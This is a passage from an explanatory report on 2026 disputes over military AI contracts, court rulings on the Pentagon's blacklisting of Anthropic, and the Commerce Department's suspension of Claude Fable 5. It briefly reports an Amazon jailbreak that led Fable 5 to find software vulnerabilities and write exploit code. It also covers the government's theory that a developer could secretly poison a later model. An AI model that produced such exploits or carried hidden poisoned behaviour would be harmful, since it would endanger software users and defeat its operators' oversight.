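| xAI | All lawful uses | None reported | The Pentagon | None reported | None reported |

### Why the same exclusion can bind differently

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say they oppose autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but their contracts may not oblige the Pentagon to avoid either. Suppose the Pentagon wants to put a language model into an armed drone system. A commander draws a ten-kilometre square on a map and sets a two-hour limit, and the system then picks out and attacks military vehicles inside the square without further human approval.

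This breaches Anthropic's terms regardless of Directive 3000.09 or how carefully the commander chose the square, because the ban has no exceptions.

Under OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon would ask whether any law, regulation or policy "requires human control" of such a weapon. If the drone system has passed the directive's tests and reviews, the Pentagon can say it has met every existing rule. The clause then adds little, because the Pentagon is promising OpenAI what Pentagon policy already requires.

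The clause would matter more if the Pentagon later relaxed its policy and OpenAI could hold it to the old one, as OpenAI says it could. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) took up that claim in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, two days after OpenAI published the wording, and emphasized the phrase "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". "Applicable law" ordinarily means the law that applies at the time, so a contract meant to preserve an old rule should say so in its operative clauses. OpenAI is probably better protected by its control of its own servers, where it could try to block the requests.

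Google's wording is weaker still. The commander would say that the square and the time limit were appropriate oversight. If Google disagreed, it would have to rely on the word "should". Contracts normally impose duties with "shall" or "will", while "should" usually states an expectation. A court might treat the sentence as evidence of what both sides thought the deal was for, but Google would struggle to prove a breach. It has also agreed that it cannot veto the operation. Under xAI's terms, the only question is whether the attack is lawful.

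The word order of Google's sentence also makes it ambiguous. "Without appropriate human oversight and control" may qualify only autonomous weapons, or it may qualify mass surveillance too. On the second reading, the contract allows domestic mass surveillance with proper human oversight and control. Google's public statement has the same ambiguity. Neither Anthropic's ban nor OpenAI's amended clause could be read that way, although OpenAI's depends on whether the surveillance was "deliberate".

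A ban can also be narrower than it looks when a company classes the banned practice as an illegal activity. In a statement that Amnesty International published in June, OpenAI (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance among the illegal activities it prohibits. A ban on illegal surveillance does not cover buying location data, which the government considers legal.

Qualified wording can serve an honest purpose. A flat ban on autonomous weapons could cover a missile defence system that has to fire before anyone can react, which was roughly Michael's complaint about Anthropic. The word "appropriate" lets a rule fit cases its drafters did not foresee, and the Pentagon used it in its own directive for years before this dispute. The problem with Google's contract is that the party it restrains also decides what is appropriate.

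### The clause for civilian agencies

In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a standard clause for civilian agencies' AI contracts, with terms similar to those the Pentagon wanted. Under the draft, suppliers would license their systems for any lawful government purpose, and a system could not refuse work because of the supplier's own discretionary policies.

The second part went further than Hegseth's January memorandum, which dealt with usage policies, because a rule about refusals affects how a developer trains its model. The argument from military command also doesn't apply to civilian agencies, since no commander in battle depends on a benefits office's chatbot. But those agencies include the immigration and law enforcement bodies that deal with people inside the United States every day, so a supplier's limits on surveillance would matter more there than in most military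 work.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Early in the war with Iran, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International called it an unlawful American strike that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Human Rights Watch said it should be investigated as a war crime. US forces were using Claude in the war, and the Maven targeting system had Claude built into it, so many people asked whether AI had helped choose the target.

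Nobody has publicly established that Claude produced or checked the target of this strike. Reports describe its role in the targeting systems, but a system's use across a campaign does not show that it was used for a particular target. In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been used in connection with the strike, and that such use would not have violated Anthropic's restrictions.

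He was right about the restrictions. They forbade weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. If Claude had put the school on a list and an officer had approved it, a human would have been involved, however little time the officer had. So the restriction that got Anthropic blacklisted would not have prevented what may be the worst thing anyone has suspected Claude of contributing to.

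The other contracts would probably have done no better. OpenAI's clause covers weapons that a model directs "independently". Google's wording is the only one that names target selection, but an officer's approval would count as oversight unless someone could show that it was inadequate. Even Directive 3000.09 might not apply, because a program that recommends targets to a planner is arguably not a weapon.

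Every supplier's contract excludes unlawful uses. The law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, so the strike was unlawful if the people who planned it failed to do so. But an honest mistake after reasonable checks may be legal, however terrible the result. To tell which had happened, a supplier would have to know what the planners saw, and Anthropic did not even know whether they had used its model.

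The case depends heavily on the quality of human review, which the contracts barely describe. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that when AI selects hundreds of targets in a short time, it is "almost impossible" for an operator to check them meaningfully, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses gave Congress a similar warning on 16 September. OpenAI's July principles come closest to addressing this problem. They require judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal" and identify the risk that reviewers will defer to the system or lack the time to assess it, but they don't specify how much time is enough.

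### Letters, a court brief and a counter-proposal

In late February, several hundred Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking their leaders to stand together and refuse the Pentagon demands that Anthropic was refusing. The strategy made sense because the Pentagon could carry out its threat to go elsewhere only if another company agreed to its terms. But xAI had already agreed, and OpenAI signed a deal that Friday.

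Most of what is known about the effort inside Google comes from *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner was a research scientist there and is a partisan witness. Nobody else has confirmed his account of his private conversations, but the dates and contract terms he gives match the press reports.

Turner doubted that Google would care if a hundred engineers left, but thought it might care about a few people it could not replace, above all Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In late February, Turner took a day or two to gather about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division on a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal.

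Dean did not stop the deal, but in March he was one of more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. They argued that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate, even though they worked for its competitors. Google itself filed nothing, despite several memos from Turner to its lawyers, while Microsoft filed its own brief.

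The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported on 18 March that the brief had added to some officials' doubts about Google, an effect its signatories may not have expected. These officials remembered Project Maven and feared Google would back out again. Staff had not changed management's mind, but for a while they had made Google look like a less dependable supplier.

Turner also wrote a 25-page counter-offer, partly on his holidays. It proposed contract language that would permit uses such as missile defence and forbid autonomous targeting without human control. A seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division that sells to the Pentagon, would advise Dean and chief executive Sundar Pichai. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days. Management could overrule it but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. The proposal was modest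 and gave staff no veto. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, told Turner to have two senior policy people evaluate the document. According to Turner, they passed him to their subordinates and never gave an answer.

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, published a letter to Pichai, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wanted Google to refuse all classified work because the company could not check what happened on classified networks. Bloomberg reports that the deal was signed at 4 p.m. the same day. Turner says that Google never announced it internally and that he learned of it late at night from a chat group.

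Fortune (2026) contrasted this with 2018, when staff got their way. The Maven letter drew several times as many signatures, at a smaller company, over a contract worth a few million dollars. In 2026 the signatories were well under one per cent of the workforce. Two competitors had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms, so a refusal by Google would have kept Gemini, but no longer AI in general, out of classified work.

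DeepMind's British staff tried a different route, voting in May to unionise. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) called the vote a bid to form the first union at a frontier AI lab. A union would give them protection and a collective voice, but limited rights over military contracts. British law can oblige an employer to bargain with a recognised union about pay, hours and holidays, but not about which customers it serves.

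### Resignations

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March. She objected that the company had not deliberated enough over surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation. By then OpenAI had amended its surveillance clause, but it kept the contract.

Turner left Google in June. So did René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, whose internal note was titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass", according to a Business Insider report relayed by Hive Security. Dean had left by early August. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information tied it to the Pentagon deal.

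Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October and spoke to the BBC. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, Kirsch thought current models were "not robust enough" for this work and Google's oversight of it was insufficient. Liguori objected more broadly, saying the company's growing military work, for Israel as well as the United States, made her ashamed to work there. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that she urged colleagues in an internal letter to "stay human".

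Google replied that it reviews public sector contracts through a consistent process and has channels for staff to raise concerns and rules against retaliation. But Liguori told the BBC that people were afraid to speak. The resignations have not led to any reported change in the contract. IBTimes UK notes that no published evidence shows Google's models selecting targets on their own, so the people who left were objecting mainly to what the terms allow and to the company's inability to find out what happens under them.

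### Staff who support military work

Nobody knows how many employees are content with the contracts, because those who are have little reason to write an open letter. A third of those who signed the April letter asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation, and the same fear may have kept other employees who objected from signing.

Some supporters at OpenAI are visible because their jobs involve government work. The company has security-cleared engineers helping the Pentagon directly. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security, publicly defended the contract. Caroline Zier, who leads its national security strategic initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. OpenAI says employees from its government partnerships team joined researchers and safety staff in shaping the July principles.

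The company justifies the work by arguing that the American military needs strong models because its adversaries are adopting them too. Hassabis has similarly argued that AI companies must work with governments if democratic values are to prevail. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, is blunter. Dennis, writing for Military.com, quotes him as saying that he admires the Google protesters' position but that their salaries let them take it.

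Turner accepts part of this argument. He wrote that even someone convinced that America must adopt autonomous weapons could supply the Pentagon under enforceable limits, and his draft allowed for missile defence. But he also signed the April letter, which asked Google to refuse all classified contracts.

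## March to November 2026: two courts rule on the Anthropic blacklisting

On 3 March 2026, four days after announcing it on X, Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, sections 3252 and 4713. Letters reached the company the next day. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, in San Francisco and Washington.

Anthropic needed two cases because Congress sends challenges under the two statutes to different courts. A company excluded under section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may hear the challenge, and Anthropic filed its petition there (Anthropic, 2026). Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation in its home district, Northern California, together with Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

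The split affected the results. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, could review the government's whole campaign against Anthropic, including the parts that no statute supported. The three judges in Washington reviewed only the Pentagon's decision under section 4713, which was much easier to defend.

### What each order did to Anthropic and its customers

Hegseth's post of 27 February went furthest. Read literally, it barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for payroll.

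The section 3252 designation was far narrower. It barred Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor, from supplying national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command and weapons. It did not affect other agencies' purchases or a contractor's private business. Section 4713 covers more products because it applies to information technology generally, including cloud services. An agency head can use it to exclude a supplier from specified procurements and to make contractors exclude that supplier from their subcontracts.

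In court the Justice Department read the section 3252 designation narrowly. Government lawyers told Judge Lin that military contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley. They said contractors could also use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of a hearing on 30 July, reports that a government lawyer also accepted that Hegseth had no authority beyond the procurement actions listed in the statute.

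On 5 March, however, the Pentagon's chief information officer had told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. The memorandum applied the ban to all contracts with the defence industry. The post, the designation and this memorandum set three different rules, and the safest course for a contractor was to follow the strictest.

Many customers reacted before it was clear which rule was right. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and several law firms advised military contractors to reconsider their ties to the company. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which does not involve weapons. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that if the measures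 stood, it could lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

### Two definitions of the same risk

Congress passed section 3252 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713, which Congress passed in 2018, covers the whole executive branch and is worded more broadly.

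| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what result | Someone can "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | Someone can "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or its information |
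| What the statute protects | National security systems | Information technology and telecommunications generally |
| What the supplier hears beforehand | Nothing, under the statute itself | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |

Suppose Anthropic trains its next military model to refuse to compile files on Americans and tells the Pentagon in advance. To blacklist the company for this under section 3252, the government would have to show that Anthropic is an adversary and that an openly announced refusal is a form of subversion, both of which are hard to argue.

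Section 4713 does not require an adversary, so the argument is about what "manipulate" means. A person can manipulate something openly and without meaning harm, by shaping how it works. The D.C. Circuit majority read the word broadly enough to cover a developer that trains restrictions into its model. On that reading, the refusal in this example counts as manipulation, no matter how open Anthropic has been about it.

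"Manipulate" can reasonably be read more narrowly. It comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. On that reading, "manipulate" would mean hostile tampering, and the statute would not cover a limit disclosed to the buyer.

The broad reading also covers many suppliers, since commercial language models are trained to refuse some requests and OpenAI's classifiers could block Pentagon requests too. The government would reply that the statute permits exclusion but does not require it, and that an official must first find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. That is a fair answer, but it means that the definition itself exempts hardly any suppliers, and they must rely on the official's judgment about what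 is necessary.

### Judge Lin's reading of the statute

Lin first ruled on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* barred the agencies from carrying out the three measures while the case continued. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon remained free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported that Lin delayed the order for seven days so the government could appeal. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay.

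On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment, a final decision without a trial, on most of its claims. By then the government had filed its full record. The government's reasons for the designation took up four pages, in a memorandum that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had signed on 2 March.

Michael argued that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that this met the definition in section 3252. Lin disagreed. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not at a supplier arguing openly about its terms. The government then argued that Anthropic's hostility in the press and an executive's question about one military operation showed that the company might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin found that nobody had explained how such conduct would lead to sabotage.

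The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic then gave the court evidence that the company could not access a model running on Pentagon systems. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in future updates. By the summer, the government was telling Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

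The remaining theory was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a later version. This is possible because testing can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, and nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads ordinary code. But those limits apply to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Nor did it claim that its own audit of Anthropic's software had found anything malicious. It distinguished Anthropic from other developers on the ground that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company.

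Lin accepted that courts owe the Pentagon deference on national security, but held that even the greatest deference could not justify a designation with no evidence behind it. She reasoned that if distrust alone were enough, a secretary could designate any supplier he found arrogant or difficult, and the conditions Congress wrote into the statute would have no effect.

Thayer objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which her ruling allows, but a much weaker reason to call the supplier a potential saboteur.

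### Punishment for speech

A company that claims retaliation under the First Amendment must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government must then prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

The government argued that the case was a contract dispute and involved no speech. Lin held that contract talks can raise matters of great public importance, including the limits on the government's use of frontier AI. The government did not dispute that the measures would deter an ordinary speaker.

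The hard question was whether the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it or for refusing its terms. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Lin also pointed out that the measures came the day after Dario Amodei publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms. That timing is weaker evidence of retaliation for criticism than it looks, because the measures also came on the day Hegseth's ultimatum expired, when a punishment for refusing would have come too.

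Michael's own memorandum is better evidence. He wrote that the risk had grown from a manageable business negotiation into an "unacceptable national security threat". Some of his reasons concerned Anthropic's terms, but others concerned its public criticism of the Pentagon. He listed its use of the talks for its own public relations and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government answered that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this for several reasons. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply chain concern. The first mention of such a risk came after the dispute reached the newspapers. The government had also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, so the supposed danger would have remained even if Anthropic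 had accepted the Pentagon's terms on 27 February.

On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had called the company hostile and the risk unacceptable, so the email makes the designation even harder to take at face value. The government cited the continued talks as proof that it had not been punishing speech. Lin concluded that officials would have quietly made a deal once they had punished Anthropic in public.

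She also noted that the White House had met Amodei in April to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

The government's fallback argument relied on *Pickering*, a line of Supreme Court cases that gives it more control over the speech of its employees and contractors than over that of ordinary citizens. For example, an agency could end a contract over speech that disrupts its work if its interest in running that work outweighs the speaker's rights. Lin held that these cases did not apply because banning a company from every agency and telling other firms not to trade with it goes far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would win even under *Pickering* because the measures were much broader than the supposed risk.

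At the hearing she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. He would not give a yes or no answer.

### Missing steps

Section 3252 lets the Pentagon skip the hearings that normally come before the government bars a contractor. To use it, the secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth wrote that none were reasonably available but never said which ones he had considered, even in the six identical letters he sent to committees of Congress. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that.

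The rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it himself while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He explained that a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI supply chain assessments, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation to match. This matters because the rule gives the assessment to an intelligence official with no stake in the deal, but Michael was judging whether Anthropic was dangerous after it had frustrated him for three months.

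The government called these errors harmless. Lin thought that Hegseth might have decided differently with better information, and that Congress might have reacted if he had briefed it properly.

She also found that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to a warning and a chance to respond. Damage to reputation usually supports such a claim only when it comes with the loss of a legal right. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied this principle to a Wisconsin law under which officials posted the names of excessive drinkers and banned shops from selling them alcohol. Anthropic had lost its good name and its right to compete for federal work. A letter from Anthropic could also have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about access to deployed models.

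Lin relied heavily on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of Chinese military companies, and the appeals court held that the company should have had a chance to respond before being listed. Anthropic, a San Francisco company, seems to have at least as strong a claim to that chance as a firm accused of ties to the Chinese military.

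Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had no power to order every agency to drop its products, because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked any constitutional authority over what the agencies use. Of Anthropic's claims, this was the closest to the steel seizure case. The order was still unlawful because of why Trump issued it and how agencies carried it out. A president who gave a similar order for a neutral reason, after proper notice, might well win in court.

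### The D.C. Circuit

Anthropic asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation until the judges could decide the case. The court refused in its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, two weeks after Lin had granted similar protection in California. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

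Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao both signed the April order and decided the case. In the April order, they described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Their view of the motive already differed from Lin's. If the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused its terms, the retaliation claim is weak, since a buyer may respond to a refusal.

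Anthropic had far more outside support than the government. By late April, the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed fifteen briefs supporting the company, from filers including 149 former judges, former service secretaries, Catholic theologians and the trade association TechNet (2026). Employees of its competitors filed one too. Thayer filed the only brief for the government.

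Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, seemed unpersuaded by any of this at the hearing on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that they questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. They suggested that the technology's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of its supplier might be enough to justify the label.

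Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time", according to Law & Crime. He said nobody disputed that Anthropic could build limits into its model, and that the company embraced doing so. Every careful developer builds in such limits, but Katsas was considering them from the position of a buyer that cannot inspect the result. He also asked what a win would achieve, since Hegseth could restart the process and be back in court within six months.

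The judges asked for more written argument two days later. By 4 June the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its decision on whether to reconsider the designation. Anthropic filed a second petition, apparently to challenge that decision, and the judges joined it to the first.

On 25 September they denied both petitions by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented, though some press reports credit the opinion to Henderson. Katsas held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, and that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job.

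Because the statute's definition was wide, the majority did not need to find that Anthropic was an enemy or planned sabotage. It was enough that a developer able and willing to train its own restrictions into a model might manipulate how the model works, and that the secretary judged this risk too great. But Anthropic's two restrictions on Pentagon work were contractual, as Lin had found, so the majority's theory fits a model Anthropic might deliver later better than the one the Pentagon was using.

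The Washington court gave less weight to motive than the San Francisco court did. In its Washington brief, quoted by Law & Crime, the government argued that it had acted on Anthropic's "conduct, not its protected speech". The majority rejected the constitutional challenge and left the designation in place despite the language in Hegseth's post and Michael's memorandum.

The courts also ruled differently on notice, though the statutes differ on this point too. Section 4713 normally gives a supplier 30 days to respond before exclusion. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency can exclude the supplier first and hear its response afterwards. Morse describes the decision as upholding an immediate blacklisting on urgent grounds. Anthropic did not receive the Pentagon's formal determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued (Anthropic, 2026).

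Anthropic argued that the matter was not urgent, because Hegseth had ordered it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The government could answer that dropping Claude at once would have hurt troops who depended on it, and that it urgently needed to stop becoming more dependent. But if Claude was safe enough to use in a war until August, it is hard to see what harm 30 days' notice would have done.

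Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, thought that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk even under section 4713. The Clearinghouse's summary omits the "not", evidently by mistake, since she would have had no reason to dissent on that ground if she thought the company met the definition. Her dissent shows that the words "any person" do not decide the question, because someone must still do, or threaten to do, one of the things on the list.

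### How far the rulings conflict

The two rulings do not necessarily conflict on the statutes. Lin did not rule on section 4713, and the D.C. Circuit did not rule on section 3252. A company can fall outside a definition that requires an adversary and still fall within one that does not.

The two courts split on retaliation under the same First Amendment, partly because they judged different acts. Lin considered a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, and she thought such extreme measures revealed a wish to punish. The other court considered an exclusion from Pentagon procurement, which, taken alone, looks more like a customer choosing its suppliers.

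That explains only part of the disagreement between the courts. Lin also found retaliation in the section 3252 designation itself, which Hegseth signed on the same day as the designation the D.C. Circuit upheld. The judges also differed over how much a court should trust an official's word. Lin compared officials' stated reasons with their actions and found that the two did not match. The D.C. Circuit majority was much more willing to leave the assessment to the secretary, particularly during a war and with a technology that judges do not understand well.

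One argument for that deference is that wrongly forcing the military to trust a supplier could get people killed, whereas a company that is wrongly excluded loses money. But other suppliers also learn from the exclusion what may happen if they argue with the Pentagon in public. And if an official distrusts a company because it criticised him, a court that defers to his distrust rejects the retaliation claim without examining it.

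### What neither court decided

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Neither held that a developer may dictate how the armed forces use a model, or that the Pentagon is entitled to a model without restrictions.

Neither court said who should set the limits on military AI. Lin did not decide whether Anthropic's two restrictions were wise, and she would presumably also have protected a company that criticised the Pentagon for using too little AI. The D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth could treat the restrictions as a risk, but not that Claude should be used for mass surveillance of Americans or that any particular surveillance would be lawful.

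Several legal questions also remain open. Lin protected Anthropic's statements about its restrictions, both in public and to the Pentagon. She did not decide whether the government had discriminated against the company's viewpoint or whether training a model is expression. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether the government could use it to force a developer to drop its restrictions.

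### Where things stood in late November

In her California opinion, Lin gave Anthropic judgment and said it was entitled to have the designation cancelled and to a permanent injunction, but she left the terms to a separate order. She also made clear that the Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that she had "permanently blocked" the designation on 27 August, which could mislead readers about the remedy.

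Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling. Later reports conflict on whether it has appealed. An appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where the government's challenge to the March injunction is already pending. Both sides had agreed to pause that challenge until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

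With both decisions in force, Anthropic has legally recovered its civilian and commercial business, but not its place as a military supplier. A Treasury official may buy Claude again, though nothing obliges the Treasury to do so. A company that builds aircraft for the Air Force may use Claude in its payroll office, but the section 4713 designation can still prevent the company from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on a Pentagon system.

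The Pentagon says it has stopped using Claude, but the withdrawal was slower and less orderly than it had suggested in February. Hegseth's six-month period ended on 27 August, the day Lin ruled, and the 180 days in the March memorandum ended on 1 September. The Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic soon after the designation, but the government told Lin in the summer that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Her August opinion still refers to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use" on Pentagon systems. The delay may be partly because the Pentagon also had to replace Claude in its contractors' products.

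On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (rehearing en banc). The government opposed the request on 18 November. A majority of the judges must agree to a rehearing, and they seldom do. Morse thinks they probably will here, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence, but the split panel, the unusual statute and a contrary ruling in California also help Anthropic.

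The full court had not acted by 20 November. If it took the case, it would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment, but the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it.

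## June to November 2026: who decides whether a model is released

Anthropic filed both lawsuits to contest its exclusion from government business after a dispute about military use. In June 2026, while the suits were pending, the Commerce Department intervened in a separate decision about whether ordinary customers could have the company's newest model.

On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of that model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and took both versions offline worldwide within hours. Lutnick lifted the last controls 18 days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

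### The letter of 12 June

Lutnick required an export licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either version, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. He did not order a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that a complete shutdown may have served a political purpose. American customers did lose access because of an order aimed at foreigners.

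The security concern came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording prompts that gets round a model's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly took the finding to the administration.

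Accounts of what happened next conflict. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He thought the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

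Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models, so others with access to the Amazon report could check the result. The government has published nothing comparable.

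Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary whose bureau administers export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers had a better opinion of Fable 5 than the letter implied.

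The government still had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Fable 5 was the Mythos model with safeguards added, and Anthropic considered Mythos's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. An official who learns that someone has got past the safeguards may not want to wait for the next person to get further. The argument would be more convincing if the government had applied it to other companies. Rozenshtein cites a report that the government had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, and Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. But the administration let Anthropic resume sales within three weeks, which it probably would not have done if it were trying to ruin the company.

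### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on export control law, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country. The department normally sets these requirements by publishing a rule, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately. It had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

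According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It fits badly because the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and named no military-intelligence use. The second, a statute allowing interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, fits better, but both provisions apply only if something is being exported.

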